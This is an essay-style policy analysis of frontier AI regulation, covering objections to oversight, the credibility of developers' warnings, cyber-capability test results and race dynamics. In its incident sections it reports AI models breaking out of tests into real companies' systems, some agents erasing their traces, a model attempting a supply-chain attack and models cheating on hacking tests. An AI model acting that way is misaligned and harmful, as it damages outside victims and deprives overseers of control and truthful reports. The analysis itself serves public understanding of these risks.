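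The objection about small models supports a wider law better than it supports no law. The other objection is hard to put into practice because the same general-purpose model can draft a birthday message and look for flaws in a power company's software, and its developer can't know before release which one customers will ask for. SB 1047 also partly addressed the worry about rigid statutes, since a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year.

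After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts, whose 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 followed. In effect, legislators who lacked information chose rules that would help them get it.

The best reply to the argument that officials know too little to regulate is that disclosure, incident reports and audits could help them find out how dangerous the models are. Hayek himself accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government could ban poisonous substances or require special precautions in their use without undermining competition, provided the benefits outweighed the costs. His argument about prices is also weakest for harm to people outside a transaction, because prices don't reflect that harm.

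Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. An agency can lift a temporary hold on a release, whereas a developer can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A legislature unsure of its rules could likewise give them an expiry date.

Amodei now thinks the argument that we know too little to regulate AI well no longer holds for the most part. It still has some force when applied to the risk of losing control of AI, because a legislature that wrote a detailed test into law today might well choose the wrong one. It is strongest against a power to block training, which requires an official to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

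### Regulating uses instead of models

Adam Thierer, of the libertarian R Street Institute, thinks the law already covers much of what people fear from AI. *Adam Thierer Testimony*, his statement to a congressional committee, lists laws against unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights laws, product recall powers, liability for defective products and common law remedies. If a bank's AI system turns down women who qualify for loans, for example, discrimination law applies to the bank just as it would if a loan officer had turned them down.

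This approach avoids much of Hayek's problem. A banking regulator already understands lending and can act on a harm that has happened, without predicting everything a general-purpose model might do. The R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* explains that under the national framework Thierer favours, states would still enforce their general laws against harmful applications and could make rules for local matters, such as police use of AI.

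Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, expressed a similar view in September 2026. Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, reported that he believed market forces could manage the risks. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Regulate the products*, reported that Huang had told a meeting on AI held by King Charles that lawmakers should regulate products and not treat AI like social media.

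Regulating products can burden companies much more than leaving matters to the market. For example, regulators must certify a new airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Regulating frontier models as products could mean compulsory tests and a power to keep unsafe models off the market. It would probably not cover models that a company uses only internally, where loss of control or runaway automated research could begin.

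Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replies to those who would regulate only how AI is used. Once a developer has built an unsafe model, he argues, the government can't enforce limits on what users do with it, let alone on what the model does. A bank will obey discrimination law because it has a licence and a reputation to lose. But a terrorist making a pathogen is already committing a crime that carries the most severe penalties, so another law against misuse would add little. And if a model escapes its developer's control, there may be no user to prosecute.

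Regulating AI development would be pointless if nobody could check compliance. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

The argument that existing law is enough would, if correct, count against every rung of the ladder, because every rung puts duties on developers rather than users. But the argument is strongest for everyday harms such as discrimination, fraud and bad advice, which are not the reason for proposing frontier oversight. It is still a good reason to keep an oversight law narrow. SB 1047 was narrow in one respect, because it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

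Thierer uses his strongest language against one of the most restrictive proposals, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman predict extremely destructive consequences for innovation, growth and free speech. They cite a projection that investment in AI infrastructure will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. They also point out that Sanders wants to fund public programmes from the AI industry's returns, which a pause would shrink.

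An indefinite pause could put much of that investment at risk, but milder rules would not. If ten developers each spent $20 million a year on testing and audits, they would spend $1.6 billion over the same eight years, or less than 0.02% of the projected investment. Delays could cost them far more than the audits, but disclosure and auditing need not cause delays.

### Slow institutions and resilience

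Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also doubt that controlling models is the main way to keep society safe, though they don't share the view that existing arrangements are good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI's capabilities improve.

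Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials. People who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle tend to ignore this delay, while defenders of the status quo tend to treat it as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make the trials faster without making them less safe. Amodei agrees on this point, writing that for technologies AI will accelerate, such as medicine, he worries more about regulation slowing progress than about it missing risks.

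The three researchers concede a good deal about risk. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly as models improve. They also accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They object to people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

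They favour many defences at once, and making models behave as intended is only one of them. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. For example, a hospital is resilient if it can keep working offline after a cyberattack, whichever model the attacker used. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI-related harm and how well it could cope and adapt. They intend these to accompany tests of the models, since the same model may be more dangerous where hospitals run outdated software.

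If organisations set the pace of AI adoption, holding back a new model for a month delays innovation less than the objection assumes. A hospital that needs two years to adopt a new tool will hardly notice. But attackers may not face the same delays. A criminal gang doesn't need clinical trials or procurement approval, so a new model could help it sooner than it helps the hospital.

Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. A company can often patch a software flaw within days of learning about it, but Amodei warns that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Even where defence is possible, defenders need to know which threats to expect, and they could learn this from developers' disclosures. The case for resilience therefore supports the lower rungs and is compatible with temporarily holding a release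 while defenders prepare. It does count against relying on a permanent ban, since Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

### The rivalry with China

American rules would restrict American developers but not Chinese ones. If a Chinese company then took the lead, the world would face the same dangers from a developer over which American voters and courts had no power, and the United States would also lose a military and economic advantage. Supporters of regulation can't dismiss this argument, because Amodei holds much the same view of the stakes. He compares a country even three years behind in powerful AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

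Huang told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, and complained that American states might produce 50 different sets of rules. He also pointed to China's energy subsidies, so regulation was only part of his explanation. His remarks in autumn 2026 were less about China overtaking America. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reported that he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, weeks after saying that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Even if he is right about 2030, an AI-assisted attack could kill thousands of people without ending the world.

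President Trump changed his tone more than his policy. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

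These statements are compatible with a modest law. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push the new Congress towards light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

How much a rule would help China depends on what it delays. Suppose American developers train a new generation of models every six months. If a regulator takes 30 days to review each finished model while its developer trains the next one, every release comes 30 days late, but the delay doesn't grow. If developers must wait 30 days before starting each training run, the delays add up, and after six generations they are 180 days behind. Whether the United States would still be ahead then depends on the size of its lead. Disclosure and audits can go on alongside research, so the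 argument that oversight would help China is very weak against them. It is somewhat stronger against a power to block releases and strongest against a power to block training.

Some rules would even help the United States stay ahead of China. A Chinese laboratory that stole an American model's weights would avoid the cost of training it, and both SB 1047 and Amodei's proposals would require developers to guard against such theft. The government can also protect the American lead by controlling chip exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Stopping that flow would slow Chinese developers without loosening safety rules at home.

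Sebastian Mallaby, an economics writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in the Council's *The AI Trilemma* (2026) that American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and sustain innovation, and that these goals partly conflict. But he thinks the race with China may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If so, a short delay in developing frontier models would matter less, and rules that made the public more willing to use AI could be an advantage.

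The argument would also be much weaker if China restricted its own developers. Huang himself wants the two governments to keep talking about AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Former Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says U.S.-China Dialogue Matters for AI Safety* (2026). An agreement would let both countries slow down without either falling behind, but only if each could verify that the other was complying.

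## How much weight the developers' warnings deserve

Whether oversight is worthwhile depends partly on how dangerous frontier AI is, and some of the most prominent warnings come from the people who sell it. A court would treat them as interested witnesses, hearing their testimony but also asking what they stood to gain and whether anyone else had seen the same thing.

### Cheap warnings and costly ones

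A statement is evidence only if the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. A salesman who says a used car runs well tells the buyer almost nothing, since he would say that about any car. If he offers to pay for every repair for three years, the buyer learns more, because the offer would ruin a dealer who sold bad cars. Economists call such an offer a costly signal.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts numbers on the difference:

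*P(serious | warning) = P(warning | serious) × P(serious) ÷ P(warning)*

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is serious, and that developers would warn about a serious danger 90% of the time. The weight their warning deserves then depends on how often they would raise a false alarm. The table compares a false-alarm rate of 60%, which might fit a warning that does the company no harm and brings it some benefit, with a rate of 10%, which might fit a warning that hurts the company. The numbers are invented for illustration.

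| Out of 1,000 imagined cases | Cheap warning | Costly warning |
|---|---|---|
| Danger is serious and developers warn | 180 | 180 |
| Danger is not serious and developers warn anyway | 480 | 80 |
| All warnings | 660 | 260 |
| Chance that the danger is serious, given a warning | 27% | 69% |

The cheap warning raises the person's belief from 20% to only 27%, while the costly one raises it to 69%.

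Applying the formula again for each company that joins in would be a mistake, because it treats their warnings as independent. Three independent warnings, each easy to make, would raise the belief to 46%. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all benefit from the same alarm, the second and third warnings add much less than independent warnings would.

False alarms can come from honest mistakes as well as dishonesty. A warning that harms the speaker's own interests is therefore good evidence that the speaker believes it, but weaker evidence that it is true.

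### What the companies gain and lose

In September 2026, the Associated Press asked experts, analysts and former government evaluators about the companies' motives for their warnings. They said the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The article, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), also pointed to the coming midterm elections and the money the companies and their investors stood to make from stock market listings.

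Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of extinction also benefits developers by drawing attention away from existing harms, such as the military use of AI to kill people. In response to the inquiry, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

The timing of the listings does look awkward. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight. A frightening warning can also serve as an advertisement, because a model that could bring down a power grid could presumably do a lot of paid work too.

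The theory fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that by September Altman was calling a listing "ill-advised", while Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. The theory also can't explain the oldest warnings. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

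Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Its prospectus mentioned "existential risks to humanity", and the shares still closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The phrase is weak evidence of danger, because securities law requires companies to tell buyers in the prospectus what could go wrong, and lawyers tend to include remote possibilities since omitting one could lead to a lawsuit. The price rise doesn't show that the warning attracted investors either, since they may have ignored it.

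Anthropic also told investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The president had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax the month before, so this risk was real. The company has also been losing allies in the AI safety movement that helped create it, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

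Warnings could also hurt developers in court. A company that has publicly said its product might kill people will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the deaths.

On balance, issuing the warnings does the companies some harm, but not a great deal. If the false-alarm rate were 30%, a warning would raise the belief in the example to 43%. The companies could make their warnings more convincing by accepting losses, such as delaying their own models or lobbying for rules that would hurt them. But the public doesn't have to rely on guessing the companies' motives, because other people have examined the models.

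### Models that broke into real systems

The most direct evidence comes from accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

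Anthropic investigated its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases, whereas OpenAI's agents had tried to erase their traces. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a similar break-in, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Google did too.

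The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an accident. During a routine test, it discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since it was founded in 2023. In one exercise, it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which is tampering with software that other people will install.

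The incidents are hard to dismiss as marketing. A developer that admits to breaking into another company invites lawsuits and regulation, and AISI is not a company seeking investors. The incidents are also evidence of present danger, since they involved real systems and real victims.

But the incidents fall well short of catastrophe. In the break-ins Anthropic disclosed, the models were carrying out hacking exercises people had given them and went after the wrong targets. That is different from an unstoppable model pursuing its own aims. The incidents do show that developers, and even a government laboratory, can't yet be relied on to keep a capable model inside a test. A more capable model could do more damage through the same kind of mistake.

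Better security around the tests would solve only part of the problem. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In July, AISI had found models cheating in every one of its tests of hacking ability.

### How well models can hack

AISI's tests also measure how fast AI models' hacking ability is growing. In April 2026 AISI gave several models a simulated attack of 32 steps on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

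AISI then built harder networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find a route that the designers didn't know about. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time.

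In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. At that price, a criminal could try hundreds of companies for less than the cost of hiring one skilled hacker for a year.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI also tested versions with their cyber safeguards switched off, which is access that ordinary customers lack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect what the models do in public use. The tests measured growing capability, and how much danger it presents now depends on how well the safeguards work.

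Safeguards may not contain that capability for long. In July AISI found that leading open-weight models, whose safeguards users can try to remove, matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap stays the same, an attacker could have a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, by the middle of 2027.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and also found a sharp improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, which Irregular calls "Elite".

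The British cyber agency responded to AISI's result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Outsiders can check some claims about hacking without access to the model. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Whether a mathematical attack works does not depend on what the company publishing it hopes to gain.

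### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

Automated AI research is harder to measure. The most quoted figures come from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. A model's time horizon is the human working time for tasks that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone. The human testers know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours.

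In November 2026 METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The pace of improvement seems more certain than the exact time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,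 Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A more serious doubt is whether tidy test tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This weakens the most dramatic forecasts, but also the suspicion that the companies only exaggerate, since they published the unflattering data themselves.

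METR found a similar weakness in work that requires judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so AI may speed up the coding long before it can do all of the research.

METR staff also examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026, with far more access than the public has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises their finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Progress that used to take a year would therefore take about six months, or between four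 and nine.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check most of its reasoning. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on the missing material. But the report acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgment. METR relies on AI companies for access to models and for free use of them.

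METR's record offers some reassurance. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated research in its February risk report, and was more worried than the company. It decided that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. It objected to the company's use of a small survey and thought the company had overlooked ways in which AI could speed up research substantially.

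Faster research isn't a catastrophe in itself, but METR's measurements suggest that the acceleration has begun at one company at least.

### Biological weapons and loss of control

There is less independent evidence for the two dangers that could kill the most people. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps an amateur release a pathogen, so researchers rely on indirect measures, such as how well the model answers questions about laboratory work.

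The broadest review is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries nominated advisers. The experts reviewed published research and did not test models themselves. They noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This finding reflects uncertainty about the risk and rests largely on the developers' own tests.

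The experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also reported wide disagreement about how likely a permanent loss of control was. The edition came out before the summer's break-ins, which make the trend more worrying but don't overturn the judgment, because people regained control each time.

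### Staff who resigned

Employees know things that outside testers don't, and those who resign give up a salary and often unvested shares.

Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, two months before the company's listing. Coxon called for a pause to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Coxon also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Someone trying to raise Anthropic's share price would be unlikely to make that accusation. The Associated Press found that the companies nonetheless used the resignation to draw attention to their own safety work.

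David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). Robinson's criticism carries weight because it concerns how OpenAI handles safety, which Robinson could observe directly in that job.

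The resignations are better evidence about the companies than about the risk of extinction. An engineer can see whether managers ignore a failed test, but has no special insight into how AI will turn out in ten years. Many people also join safety teams because they already fear a catastrophe, and some of them would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were small.

Some of those who stayed are worried too. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer think it would be safe to release the companies' strongest unreleased models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. These views are consistent, but it is easy to misreport the first as a claim about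 the models on sale today.

### Experts who doubt the catastrophe

Some experts reject these warnings. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio for their work on neural networks, told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models lacked even a cat's ability to plan and understand the physical world.

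Events since then have weakened the part of this argument about planning, at least for tasks done on a computer, because a model that finds its own way through a defended network has planned many steps ahead. LeCun's other argument, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate and that people can design machines without one, has held up better. The break-ins don't refute it, but they do show that a model with no desire for power can still cause harm by pursuing an assigned task recklessly.

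Other doubters, including Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues, accept that the models are powerful but question what follows from that. Newsroom America reported that after METR's November results, Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Shoker objects that a legislature that spends all its time on future dangers will neglect present ones, an objection that would apply even if the risk of catastrophe were real.

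In the largest survey of the field, AI researchers disagreed about the risk of catastrophe, but many took it seriously. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

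Only about 15% of the researchers invited to take the survey in late 2023 did so. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting catastrophes that have never happened. But the respondents came from a much wider group than the frontier developers' staff, so the executives who now profit from the worry did not invent it.

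## Why developers do not simply slow down on their own

A company that thinks its next model could kill people can decide not to build it. David Sacks made this point in September 2026, just after Amodei called for slower progress. He asked why AI companies would need the government's approval to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. Two days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that none of the companies calling for restraint had named a model it would delay.

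Some people who take the warnings more seriously than Sacks does think the companies should stop altogether. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty predicts that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the American states' threshold.

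Yoshua Bengio's October 2026 essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urged safety-minded employees to resign. Experienced AI researchers are scarce, so a mass departure would slow a company down. But if only the most careful people leave, the company may continue at nearly the same speed with fewer people to object.

Amodei opposes a general halt but wrote on 30 November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman made a similar promise the same day, saying OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. Each company would decide for itself whether its condition for stopping had been met.

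### The race between two companies

Companies may keep building a technology they fear because they are in a race. Imagine two equally capable developers, A and B. Each can either race or take the time to be careful. The scores below, invented for illustration, combine everything a company cares about, including profit and its own share of the danger.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
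| A races | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 8 points by being careful too and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by being careful and 4 by racing. Racing therefore gets A two more points whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both race and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each if both had been careful.

The best answer to Sacks is that AI executives could sincerely ask the government to slow everyone down while refusing to slow down alone.

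If the government imposed a penalty worth 3 points on any company that races, being careful would become the better choice whatever the other company does. A company that raced alone would get 7, less than the 8 it would get by being careful. If both raced, each would get 1, and either could get 2 by being careful instead.

The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If inspectors caught only half of the companies that raced, a 3-point penalty would take an average of 1.5 points from each, and racing would still be the better choice. To deter racing, inspectors would have to catch more than two-thirds. Existing fines are also small. If a point stood for $1 billion, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be a thousandth of a point.

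### When companies might hold back anyway

The table leaves out how close the race is. This is central to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman mathematically model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI is safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster.

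The teams also dislike losing to each other, and Armstrong and colleagues call the strength of this dislike enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s − Δ*, which is then its chance of winning safely. If it lets the leader win, the result is worth *(1 − e) × s* to it. Overtaking is the better choice whenever *s* is greater than *Δ ÷ e*, so the most safety the leader can afford is:

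*s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1*

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.4 cuts that to 20%, and with a lead of 0.5 the leader can take every precaution. Halving the enmity while keeping the original lead of 0.1 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. These percentages depend on the model's simple assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show why a company with a comfortable lead can be more cautious than one whose competitor is a few weeks behind.

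Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger can increase when there are more teams, and also when teams know how capable each one is, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners.

Information about how carefully a rival behaves can have the opposite effect. Companies compete again with each generation of models, so they can punish one another for racing. Suppose A and B both stay careful until one of them races, after which both race for good. A company that breaks the truce gets 10 once and then 4 in every later round, instead of 8 each time. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, keeping the truce is worthwhile when:

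*8 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 10 + 4d ÷ (1 − d)*

This means *d* must be at least one-third, so even a fairly impatient company would keep the truce. If its rival took two rounds to notice the cheating, *d* would have to be at least 0.58. Embedded evaluators could therefore help the companies trust one another as well as inform the public.

An agreement to slow down is easier to keep between two companies than among ten, since any one of them can break it, and some of the competitors are in China. It also depends on each company expecting the others to retaliate if it breaks the agreement. If the first company to automate AI research would leave the others permanently behind, it would have no retaliation to fear. The companies say they expect something close to this, so the argument that competition keeps them from slowing down is strongest in the situation that worries them most.

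Amodei believes there is also a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the table, a reward of more than 2 points for being careful would work as well as a penalty for racing.

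There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within the next eight months. But Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy, because it works best for the company in the lead, and leading speeds up the whole field.

The case for stopping alone depends on how other developers would react. Suppose three developers each create a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, or about 6% in total. If one stops and the other two carry on as before, the total falls to about 4%. If the other two hire its staff, win its customers and speed up until each creates a 3% chance, the total returns to about 6%. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth, and a company that cites the second to justify continuing has an obvious interest in believing it.

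### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Sacks is right that a company can slow down without anyone's permission, but agreeing with competitors to slow down is legally riskier. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors simply agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits, and a pact to delay new models could look like that kind of agreement.

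Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust claim. A society of professional engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. Competitors may not agree to limit competition because they consider it too dangerous, but Congress can limit it by law.

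Cooperation between companies can also slow work on technology that protects the public. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop them. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI companies that agreed to slow down together might likewise lose some of their reason to compete on safety.

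Other kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk. When companies share test methods or agree on a technical standard, courts usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Competitors may also lobby the government together, even for a rule that would restrict competition. AI companies therefore take less legal risk by asking Congress to slow them all down than by agreeing among themselves to slow down.

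A promise by several companies not to train models above a certain capability until they had matching safeguards might violate antitrust law. The current administration might choose not to prosecute, but a later one could, and so could a state. Customers who thought the delay had harmed them could sue for three times their losses.

In 2023 comments to the Commerce Department, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law permits. This was a smaller request than an exemption, and guidance would not prevent private lawsuits. Congress could offer more protection. Under a law first passed in 1984, companies that register a joint research venture with the government face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. The Defense Production Act goes further, giving companies a defence against antitrust suits when they act under a government-approved voluntary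 agreement. The Trump administration used it in 2020 to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

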